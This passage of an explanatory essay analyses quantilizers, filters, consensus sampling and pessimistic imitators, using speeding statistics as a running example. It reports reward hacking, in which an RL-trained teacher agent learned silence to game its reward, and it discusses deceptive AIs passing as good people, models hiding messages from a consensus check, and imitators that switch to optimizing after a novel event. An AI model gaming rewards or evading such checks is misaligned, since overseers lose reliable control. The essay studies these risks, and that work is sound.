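A filter gives each act a weight of 0 or 1, so if it removes a fraction m of the base distribution's probability, its effective q is 1 − m. Quantilizing the filtered distribution then gives an effective q of q(1 − m). But the weight exp(−λx) has no maximum, because it keeps growing as x falls, so its effective q is zero and the guarantee places no limit on harm.

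In the example, the average weight is about 1.5, while a car going 40 mph below the limit has a weight of about 22,000. Reweighting therefore makes that act about 15,000 times as likely as it was, and it increases the probability of even slower driving by a larger factor. If such slow driving causes pile-ups, reweighting has made a rare danger much more common. An agent that ranks acts by speed happens to discard these slow cars, and no act it keeps is more than 4.5 times as likely as it was among the original drivers. But an agent that ranks acts by fuel saved might well choose to drive that slowly.

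Designers can restore the guarantee by capping the weights, for example by giving every lawful speed a weight of 1 and applying the discount only above the limit. The average weight is then 0.54, and with q at 0.1 the multiplier is 18.5. The cap protects against harms that uncapped weights would have magnified, but it also leaves more speeding in the distribution, whose top tenth is at least 4.7 mph over the limit.

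Standard fine-tuning also produces exponential weights, at least in theory. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual training objective, which rewards a high score and penalizes departure from the original model. The exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the training. Subtracting a safety penalty from the score therefore reweights outputs in the same way. If scores span a finite range S, no output can become more than exp(βS) times as likely, though that limit may be enormous when β is large.

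Users of a language model can also reweight informally, through the prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a model trained on human text how "a good person" would do the task. In effect, this weights each act by the chance that someone who does it would fit the description. That chance can't exceed 1, so the guarantee still holds, though with a larger multiplier. If 60% of behavior fits, the multiplier rises by a factor of at most 1.7.

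A driver who does 8 mph over the limit may fit the description about as well as one who keeps to it. If so, the two get nearly equal weights, and reweighting hardly changes the distribution of speeds. The post warns that the model may imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good, and that also asking for an extremely capable person makes a bad outcome more likely. One commenter on the post expects an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection, which seems right for habits that most people share.

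### Filters that make mistakes

Real filters miss some violations and flag some clean acts. Suppose 5% of acts are violations, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of every 100 acts, 0.5 violations and 90.25 clean acts remain, so p falls from 5% to about 0.55%. With q at 0.1, the worst-case violation rate falls from 50% to about 5.5%.

Cutting q ninefold, to 0.011, cancels this gain and returns the worst case to 50%. That takes only about 3.2 extra bits of selection. A developer who optimizes harder because the data is cleaner can therefore end up with the same guarantee on violations as before and a much worse one on everything else.

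The calculation also doesn't account for which violations the filter misses. Mistakes tend to occur near the line, where acts on both sides look alike. Suppose the filter on the road measures each speed with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 2 mph) and deletes every driver whose measured speed is above the limit. It catches 93% of speeders, but 16% of the drivers it lets through are still speeding. Since they are the fastest, they fill the top tenth that the agent samples from, so the agent speeds on every trip, by 1.8 mph on average.

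This is still far better than 13.5 mph over the limit, and a margin removes most of the remaining speeding. If the filter allows only readings at least 4 mph below the limit, fewer than 1% of the remaining drivers are speeding, and the agent speeds on about 8% of its trips. But the multiplier for other harms rises from 31 to 75. A sensible margin therefore depends on how large the filter's errors are, and an inaccurate filter leads to either more violations or more unforeseen harm.

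Errors are harder to find when the bad acts are rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a model that nearly always gives a good output but has many different bad ones, which a flawed judge scores too highly. Developers can have experts label a sample of outputs, which corrects the judge on those outputs. If 100 equally likely bad outputs together make up 1% of what the model produces, the paper's theorem implies that even after experts label 7,000 ordinary outputs, there is at least a 95% probability that enough errors remain for strong optimization to concentrate on them.

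The proposed alternative is to draw the outputs for labeling from a distribution that favors outputs a trained model might plausibly produce. About 1,500 labels are then enough to find every bad output with 95% probability. This suggests checking a filter on the acts the agent selects, since the filter may show no problem on ordinary acts. Common rule-bending, such as speeding, is easier to detect because finding it doesn't take thousands of labels.

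### Cutting off the top as well

A cruder approach needs no judgment about individual acts. If the highest scores are suspicious, the agent could skip them and sample from, say, the 80th to the 90th percentile. Another comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* proposes the 85th to the 95th, on the grounds that the acts with the highest scores are often not the ones with the highest true value.

In the driving example, the band from the 80th to the 90th percentile runs from 8.0 to 10.7 mph over the limit. The agent averages 9.3 mph over instead of 13.5, but it still speeds on every trip. The multiplier remains 10 because the band holds a tenth of human behavior. To get a lawful band of the same size, the designers would have to skip the fastest 69% of drivers, which gives exactly the same agent as filtering at the limit with q = 0.32. Cutting off the top filters acts by their score under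 U, so it removes violations only to the extent that they score higher than everything else.

Skipping the top-scoring acts lowers the violation rate more when violations are few and concentrated at the top. In the earlier example, 5% of acts were violations, and they scored one standard deviation higher on average. They made up 18% of the top tenth and about 9% of the next tenth. Skipping the top tenth therefore halves the violation rate, but the rate is still nearly twice the 5% found in human behavior.

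The case for the cut is strongest when very high scores are mostly errors. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* models the score as true value plus noise, with much more noise on some acts than on others. A very high score then usually means that the noise was large. In the model, acts with scores fairly close to zero have the highest expected true value, and acts with extreme scores are worth about as much as the average act, so a maximizer gains nothing by choosing them. Because these extreme acts aren't especially harmful either, the model supports the cut more as a way to get better results than as a safeguard.

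The same report describes a counterexample called "Goodhart's rollercoaster". When errors come from several sources with different averages, expected true value can dip at middling scores as well as at extreme ones, so a band in the middle may be a poor choice. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly expects that in most cases the lower band will contain bad acts too.

*Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that the cut would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that proving this would require many extra assumptions about the utility function or the acts. The best strategy depends on what the designers know about the score's errors. If they know only the average gap between score and true value over ordinary behavior, Taylor's result applies, and a plain quantilizer has the best worst case. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*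 makes the stronger assumption that the score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty and a test of how reliable that estimate is on ordinary acts. The best strategy is then often still a quantilizer, but sometimes it excludes the top-scoring acts because their estimates are too noisy to trust.

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes atypical answers, so a high-scoring act keeps its rank if it is typical, whereas a fixed cut would discard every act above the 90th percentile.

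Designers can also weaken the preference for top-scoring acts without a sharp cutoff. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold", the strength of selection beyond which true reward starts to fall. It also lists a pattern in which true reward falls at first but recovers under stronger selection, so weakening selection could reduce true reward. For robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tests a soft version of best-of-N, which draws from 75 candidates with probabilities that rise with their scores. No single degree of softness was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

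Filtering and reweighting do little about a habit that most people share. They work when bad acts have extreme or uncertain scores. Driving 8 mph over the limit gets a good but unremarkable score, and the training data of a scorer trained on traffic includes thousands of similar cases, so the score has little uncertainty.

### Combining several sources of behavior

If designers can't trust any single base distribution, they might use several and keep to the acts on which the distributions agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that does this without anyone having to say which acts are unsafe. The designers supply k distributions, at least s of which they believe are safe, though they needn't know which ones, and choose a number of rounds, R.

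In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k distributions at random and draws a candidate from it. It looks up the probability of that candidate under all k distributions, and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

A candidate almost always passes if every source assigns it about the same probability, and usually fails if only one source assigns it a high probability. If R candidates in a row fail, the algorithm returns nothing.

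The chance of returning a given act in one round is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the sources assign to it. This average can't exceed the act's average probability under the s safe sources, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the chance of returning an unsafe act is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s sources. This guarantee has the same form as the quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q, and it holds for every definition of unsafe.

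Suppose three courier firms supply the data. Drivers at two of them run a red light on 1% of trips, and drivers at the third on 60%. Pooling the data gives a red-light rate of 21%. In a single round, consensus sampling with s = 2 selects running a red light 1% of the time and abstains 29.5% of the time. With three rounds, it abstains on fewer than 3% of trips and selects running a red light on 1.4%, below its limit of 3%.

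A quantilizer could sample from the acts the algorithm accepts, although the algorithm itself doesn't optimize for a high score. At q = 0.1, that quantilizer would run the light on at most 14% of trips, even if doing so always saved time. A quantilizer that sampled from the pooled data could run it on every trip.

Consensus removes a bad habit peculiar to one source but keeps one that all the sources share. If drivers at all three firms run red lights on 30% of trips, the sources agree completely, so the algorithm accepts every candidate, never abstains and runs the light on 30% of trips. Similarly, three groups of drivers who all average 3 mph over the limit produce an agent that averages 3 mph over.

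An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows the same effect. Two sources produced random or nearly random strings of 64 bits, while a third hid a message in its strings. Consensus sampling strongly suppressed long messages, but a one-bit message appears by chance in about half of all ordinary strings, so the algorithm had little basis for rejecting strings that contained it.

They also tested the method on images. For each of 30 prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The source that hid the number was also easy to catch, because it gave all its probability to a single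 picture.

Designers could make the method stricter by including a source that never breaks the rule and setting s to 1. The algorithm then always rejects any act that this source never does, because the act's smallest probability across the sources is zero. In the speed example, if all the drivers are one source and the lawful drivers are another, the agent samples exactly what a filter at the speed limit would leave. Each round fails 69% of the time, so with ten rounds the algorithm abstains on 2.5% of trips. With s = 1, though, a single malicious source can make the algorithm abstain every time.

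Abstention is a bigger problem for language models. Even harmless models may overlap very little, because they word the same answer differently and the differences can accumulate over a long text. The method is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated use.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often and that unsafe models can collude to manipulate which candidates pass. Its own version never abstains. If all R candidates fail, it returns one of those that came closest to passing. This fallback adds a term to the risk bound, and the term is small only if the fallback is rarely needed. If each round has a 1% chance of success and the algorithm runs ten rounds, about 90% of its outputs come from the fallback,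 and these are acts on which the sources disagreed. A car in moving traffic can't abstain either, so its designers would have to supply a default act for when no candidate passes and choose that act's distance from the limit themselves.

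## When the base distribution is a learned model of people

The parcel example gave exact probabilities for what drivers do. Nobody has these for real human behavior, so designers would have to record what people do, train a model to predict it, and use the model's predictions as γ. If people speed on 30% of trips, a good model will give speeding a probability of about 30%. But it will also give some probability to acts that nobody in the data would do, because the data can't rule them out. Ranking acts by score, as a quantilizer does, doesn't separate these errors from real human habits.

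### Close to the model, far from the person

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pursues an imperfect utility function while a limit on KL divergence keeps it close to a base policy. This resembles the usual training of language models described earlier. KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the agent's acts. Since a quantilizer's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log₂(1/q) bits.

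The base policy in the paper is a Bayesian imitator. It starts with many candidate models of a trusted person, gives more weight to those that predict the person's recorded acts well, and averages their predictions.

An example in the paper shows why closeness to such an imitator may not mean closeness to the person. Suppose a driver never runs red lights, but the model gives running one a probability of 0.5%. By the measure used in training, the model is excellent, only about 0.007 bits away from the driver. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes does something the driver never does. A 0.1-quantilizer built on this model could run the light on 5% of trips, whereas one built on the driver's true behavior would never run it.

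Standard training does little to stop a learned model of people from giving a little probability to things people never do. It penalizes the model heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly penalizes this error.

In familiar situations, more data lowers the estimated chance of an act that has never been observed. After 1,000 trips without a red-light violation, a simple Bayesian estimate of the chance of one on the next trip is about 0.1%, and after a million such trips it is about one in a million. The paper's main theorem concerns new situations, where more data doesn't help in this way.

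Total variation distance can be a worse measure of closeness. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent allowed to differ from drivers by 0.1 on this measure could phone in the bomb threat from the parcel example 10% of the time, even if its model of drivers were perfect and no driver would ever do so. A limit on KL divergence or on the density ratio would at least forbid that.

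### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

The theorem applies when some event E happens for the first time. E could be the appearance of a new kind of road layout, or a moment when the agent's next act would send an email to the White House. The theorem assumes an idealized imitator whose candidate models are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's initial weight.

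For each program that predicts the person, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy that scores almost as high as possible. Let Δ be the number of extra bits. These bits encode E, the utility function, the threshold at which the search accepts a policy, and the search itself, which takes a small fixed amount of code.

The longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Until E happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them. Adding up over all the programs, the switching versions hold more than 2^−Δ of the total weight when E occurs. If π* is the high-scoring policy and ξ is the imitator, every sequence of acts a therefore satisfies

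$$\xi(a) \;>\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The density ratio between the high-scoring policy and the imitator is thus below 2^Δ, however well the person behaved in the data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with the difficulty self-driving car developers have had with road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

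The inequality also applies directly to a quantilizer that chooses whole plans. If π* always follows one plan and no other plan scores as high, the quantilizer chooses that plan with probability at least min(1, 2^−Δ/q). Suppose Δ is 20, so that the plan's probability under the model is about one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer might choose it about once in 100,000 decisions, and a 0.001-quantilizer about once in 1,000. If q is 2^−20 or less, the quantilizer chooses it every time. If the 1/q guarantee held relative to a person who would never follow the plan, the probability would be zero at every q.

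Real values of Δ could be much larger than 20, and nobody can compute them exactly. If Δ were 500, no quantilizer that works by drawing samples could find the plan, since a thousand draws give only about 10 bits of selection. But an agent that quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.1 can accumulate 500 bits in about 150 decisions. It can also imitate people until something new happens and apply its selection then.

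For common rule-bending, the model's uncertainty matters less than people's actual habits, which take only a few bits to select. As q shrinks, a quantilizer will therefore usually adopt people's profitable bad habits long before it reaches acts that only the model's uncertainty allows. In an unfamiliar situation, though, habit and uncertainty may both make an act more probable. For example, a model with no data on how drivers behave on a new kind of road may well give substantial probability to "ignore the speed limit", because the rule is very short and people sometimes follow it already.

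Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator with no optimizer on top is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. They also address the worry that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a model that predicts human behavior in most contexts but optimal behavior in a few special ones is a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset. Their argument is compatible with the theorem. A cumbersome explanation gets little weight, so an agent that samples once will rarely act on it, but an optimizer can seek it out.

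### How far the person has to be trusted

Cohen and colleagues assume only that the person avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. This assumption is reasonable for takeovers or murders but false for speeding. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) uses a driver who sometimes exceeds the limit as an example of an expert whose behavior violates the constraints designers want.

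If the assumption holds and the person never does the forbidden act, an agent with any finite KL divergence from the person can never do it either. If the person sometimes does it, the agent can do it more often, but this uses up some of the allowed divergence. For example, if the person does it 5% of the time, a limit of about 4.3 bits on a single decision allows the agent to do it every time. Even with a perfect model of the person, designers would then have only the p/q bound.

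### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

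Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation. The researchers built the limit into the agent's architecture because the usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. The penalty was either too weak to restrain the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

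The agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long series of empty replies earns a steady reward. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself gave further empty turns a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The agents allowed 10 nats used nearly all of them on the same strategy, with moderate success.

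GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also judged the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's 96% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to Mixtral but exceeded it relative to the people Mixtral learned from. Their doubt is a judgment, because nobody counted such conversations in the training data, which could include transcripts with blank turns.

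When the researchers retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, but the agents still had enough budget to make the switch. A developer who monitors only divergence per token could therefore miss the problem.

The experiment supports the argument's claim that simple behavior is easy to reach. It doesn't show that the best-scoring behavior is usually simple, and a silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. It was also a small test on one model.

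### Asking for help when models disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the person by how plausible they are given the data. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each act the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the person to act.

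Suppose two models of the driver are still plausible when the imitator reaches an unfamiliar junction. One gives stopping a probability of 90% and driving on 10%, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator stops with probability 60%, drives on with probability 10% and asks for help with probability 30%. If a third plausible model gives stopping a probability of 100%, the imitator never drives on by its own choice and asks for help with probability 40%.

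As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the person among its candidates, it never gives an act a higher probability than the person does. The chance that it ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's initial weight, so designers can make this chance small by choosing a small α.

A quantilizer can use these lowered probabilities as its base distribution. If they add up to less than q, it still multiplies each by 1/q, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If q is 0.1 and they total 0.05, it asks for help half the time. It is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the real person to choose any given act, and it never chooses an act the person never does.

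This removes violations that exist only in the model, but not those that people commit. After thousands of recorded trips, all the plausible models will predict that drivers often speed, so taking the minimum hardly lowers the probability of speeding. When the agent chooses for itself, it can still speed at a rate of up to p/q, and when it asks for help, the person who takes over speeds as often as before.

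### What asking costs

In a toy example by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, a program imitates a travel agent who chooses types of restaurant for three fussy clients. There are about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps, the program asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so the program asked for help with about 4% of the requests.

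The guarantee is far weaker than this result. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking, so that probability must eventually approach zero. But the bound grows with 1/α³ and with the reciprocal of the true model's initial weight. With equal initial weights in the toy example, it is roughly 10⁵⁰. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the bound places no useful constraint on a run of that length.

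Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the imitator, discussed whether it could ask fewer questions. One gave an example with N equally plausible models, only one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe. On each of the others, a single wrong model raises a false alarm. The imitator can't distinguish these cases, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by the true model's initial weight. For a realistic model of a person, that number could be astronomically large.

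The post's author agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early, and each mistake would eliminate many of them at once. Only models that predict well and then deliberately err at a chosen moment would be hard to remove.

Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when people act predictably and there are two possible acts. Suppose malicious models have a total initial weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts without asking if the models predicting one act outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other act. It then needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.01%, that is about a hundred, compared with about 10,000 in the worst case above. It is unclear whether ε/δ is small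 enough in practice, and one participant thought it might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The rule is aimed at malicious models, so it doesn't address borderline acts like speeding, which the true model of a driver who speeds also predicts.

The imitator also has no practical version to test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues is a similar, more practical method, but it too keeps habits that all its sources share. The theory behind the imitator also assumes that the true model of the person is among the candidates, which is unlikely for a real person.

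Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the need for help in another way. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, an agent asks a mentor when its situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks, both tend to zero, provided that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. Progress can be slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. Success is measured against the mentor's own performance, so an agent that matches a rule-bending mentor counts as successful.

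*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes reward almost all the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from anything new and sees much to lose, so it avoids novelty. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low. A mentor also takes over at random, and the probability of a takeover starting falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

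They prove that the optimizing part of the agent never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This helps prevent acts no mentor would ever do, but gives little protection against minor violations. Once a mentor has driven over the speed limit, the theorem doesn't restrict how often the agent speeds, whereas a quantilizer would keep the rate within p/q.

### Prompting for a good person

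Designers of language-model agents can change the learned distribution much more easily with a prompt. As described earlier, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes reweighting it by asking how "a good person" would do the task. The post raises a concern about whom strong selection would pick from the people who fit that description. A model asked for the work of a good and capable biologist might normally imitate one who could plausibly be alive today. Selecting the best of many answers favors that biologist on the best day of their life, then biologists more capable than any who exist, and perhaps a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

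The prompt can't remove the deceptive AI, because an AI that pretends well enough fits the description perfectly. Suppose the model gives it a probability of one in a million, and 60% of behavior fits the prompt. The prompt then raises its probability to about 1.7 in a million. If its answers score best, a 0.001-quantilizer will choose one of them about 0.17% of the time.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since a larger model might bring the same improvement with less computation than drawing so many samples. A commenter replies that a quantilizer should instead be compared with an optimizer that doesn't use a generative model. A quantilizer can be safer than such an optimizer if its training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The commenter worries more about an unsafe training distribution. With the numbers above, a deceptive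 AI would still be rare at q = 0.001, but a profitable habit shared by 5% of people could already account for every choice at q = 0.05.

Another reply suggests training the model on its own outputs, so that its typical result gradually improves. With a quantilizer, this would make rule-bending accumulate, even though each round of quantilizing would look like mild selection from normal behavior. If a model perfectly learns the choices of a 0.1-quantilizer, and learns from nothing else, then quantilizing it at 0.1 gives the same result as quantilizing the original people at 0.01. In the earlier example, where violations made up 5% of acts and scored somewhat higher on average, their share would rise to 18% in the first round, 36% in the second and 54% in the third.

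### People who are too easy to predict

A very accurate model of one person has the opposite problem, because it leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Suppose a driver nearly always goes 5 km/h over the limit on a certain road, and the model gives this a probability of 99.9%. Even if every alternative scores higher, a 0.1-quantilizer will do what the driver does 99% of the time. To do something else more than half the time, it needs a q below 0.002, and most of its choices will then be acts that may be in the model only because of the model's errors.

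The person could deliberately act at random to create more variety, but it isn't clear how to do this well. Designers could instead vary the situation slightly and predict what the person would do each time. They might change the order of a list of options, make the room a little warmer, or suppose the person had just thought of a particular word. The reasoning is that people often fail to choose a good plan because it didn't occur to them, and a small change might have brought it to mind.

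But some changes make decisions worse. Someone deciding whether to wear a jacket will choose badly if the model has changed the temperature. Changes can also lead people to bend rules. If a driver feels late in some versions of the situation, the driver will probably go faster in those versions, and a quantilizer that rewards speed will pick them.

Designers could also skip the model of people and favor acts that have little impact on the world. That would create variety, but driving 5 km/h over the limit has little impact on most trips, so it would probably remain common.

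Pooling the behavior of many people is a simpler way to get variety. A pool that includes careful drivers gives the quantilizer lawful acts to choose from, but it also contains the few drivers who run red lights or cut through the precinct. How much the pool helps depends on how many people break the rule and by how much.

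## How often people bend rules, and by how much

How often a quantilizer breaks a rule depends on how many people break it, how large their violations are, and whether larger violations score higher. Measurements of drivers, taxpayers and players of laboratory honesty games give at least rough values for all three. For some everyday rules, most people are violators.

### Speeds at the roadside

In the summer of 2015, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration measured traffic speeds in 24 areas that differed in region, terrain and level of urbanization. According to its full report, it recorded more than 12 million speeds at 677 sites. *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018) summarizes the results. The UK Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) gives figures for 2024 from 78 automatic counters.

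For *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (2025), Campolettano, Kusano and Victor used sensors on Waymo's driverless taxis to measure the speed of oncoming traffic in Phoenix and San Francisco on two dry weekdays in September 2024. All three work for Waymo.

| Road | Over the limit | More than 5 mph over | More than 10 mph over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US freeways, 2015 | 70.1% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
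| US major arterial roads, 2015 | 58.7% | 36.2% | 18.1% |
| US minor arterial and collector roads, 2015 | 60.3% | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| Phoenix and San Francisco streets, 2024 | 33–49% | 10–23% | 2–8% |
| British motorways, cars, 2024 | 44% | – | 7% |
| British 30 mph roads, cars, 2024 | 43% | – | 4% |
| British 60 mph single carriageways, cars, 2024 | 9% | – | 1% |

About 36% of speeders on American freeways were within 5 mph of the limit, and 29% were more than 10 mph over it. On British 30 mph roads, about 9% of speeders were more than 10 mph over the limit.

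These methods have different limitations. The British counters stand only where no junction, hill, sharp bend or speed camera slows drivers down, so the Department for Transport expects less speeding on the network as a whole. The Waymo figures are averages over a stretch of road, which hides short bursts of speed. The American survey is more than ten years old.

The made-up drivers in the earlier speed example averaged 3 mph over the limit, with a standard deviation of 6 mph. A normal curve fitted to the measured shares of freeway drivers who exceed the limit at all and by more than 10 mph has a mean of 3.9 mph over and a standard deviation of 7.4. The curve puts 44% of drivers more than 5 mph over, very close to the measured share. If it also holds for the fastest drivers, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks driving by speed would always go at least 13 mph over the limit, and would average 17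 mph over. On British 30 mph roads, the same method gives a minimum of 7 mph over and an average of 10.

Filtering out every speeder would remove 70% of the freeway traffic, almost the same share as in the earlier example. On the British 30 mph roads it would remove only 43%, so with q at 0.1 the multiplier for other harms would be about 18 instead of 32.

Speeding saves drivers little time. Driving ten miles at 75 mph instead of 70 saves 34 seconds. But a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so it ranks the faster drive higher however small the saving.

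The share of violators also depends on where authorities set the limit. At the few English 20 mph sites with usable counters, 76% of cars exceeded the limit, though the Department for Transport warns that these sites are mostly through routes and don't represent 20 mph roads in general. *What's the Safety Impact of Raising Speed Limits?*, a statement by the motoring organization AAA republished by the radio station WLAQ, reports that violations became more likely after authorities lowered limits. A change in the law can therefore raise p sharply even if nobody drives differently.

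How often people break a rule also depends on whether they can. Only 2% of articulated lorries exceeded their limit on British motorways, compared with 36% on single carriageways. The law requires lorries to carry devices that cap their speed at 56 mph, which probably explains the low motorway figure. Designers who recorded lorry drivers only on motorways would greatly overestimate how often they obey the limit on other roads.

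### Rolling through stop signs

Observers at stop signs usually find that most drivers don't stop completely. For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections over five hours. About 24% stopped completely, 71% slowed down and rolled through, and 5.5% didn't stop at all. Streetsblog Chicago's *More video showing drivers are no more likely to stop at signs* (2016) reports that 39 of 61 drivers in a reader's video of one intersection didn't stop completely.

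In Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, nearly 50% of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. This is the lowest of the three figures, even though the choice of sites and the groups' interests might have inflated it. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for stricter enforcement, its partner in the study provides automated enforcement, and they picked sites where residents had raised safety concerns.

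None of these is a random sample of intersections, and the rate varies greatly with traffic. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a list of research, cites a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer in which only 15% of drivers stopped completely when no other vehicles were around. The rate also depends on what counts as a stop. Another study on the list counted only vehicles that stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than the law.

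Nearly all of the Connecticut violators at least slowed down, so their violations were borderline. But if driving straight through saves the most time, the 5.5% who did so all fall in the top tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer would drive straight through on 55% of its trips.

### A few offenders or nearly everyone

Roadside counters record vehicles, so they can't show whether the same people speed every day, but their counts do limit how concentrated speeding can be among drivers. If all drivers cover the same distance, any tenth of them can account for at most a seventh of freeway speeding, because 70% of freeway vehicles are speeding. On the same assumption, a tenth of drivers could account for about half of the freeway driving at more than 10 mph over the limit, and for all such driving on British 30 mph roads.

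Surveys give some idea of how many people commit the more serious violations. In a 2022 AAA survey that Campolettano and colleagues cite, nearly half of drivers said they had gone more than 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past 30 days, and about 35% said they had gone more than 10 mph over on a residential street.

The second figure is lower than one would expect if all drivers were equally prone to speeding this much. In Phoenix and San Francisco, between 2% and 8% of vehicles were more than 10 mph over the speed limit at any given time. A driver who made 60 trips a month, with a 2% chance of speeding that much on each trip, would have a 70% chance of doing it at least once. So a minority of drivers may commit most of these violations, or many drivers may not notice or admit them. The comparison is rough, because the survey was national and the streets in the two cities weren't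 all residential.

For pooled data, the bound depends only on p, regardless of who commits the violations. But who commits them matters to designers who can choose whom to record. If a tenth of drivers commit all the serious violations, leaving those drivers out solves much of the problem. Getting rid of ordinary speeding on freeways this way would require discarding most drivers.

### Income that nobody else reports

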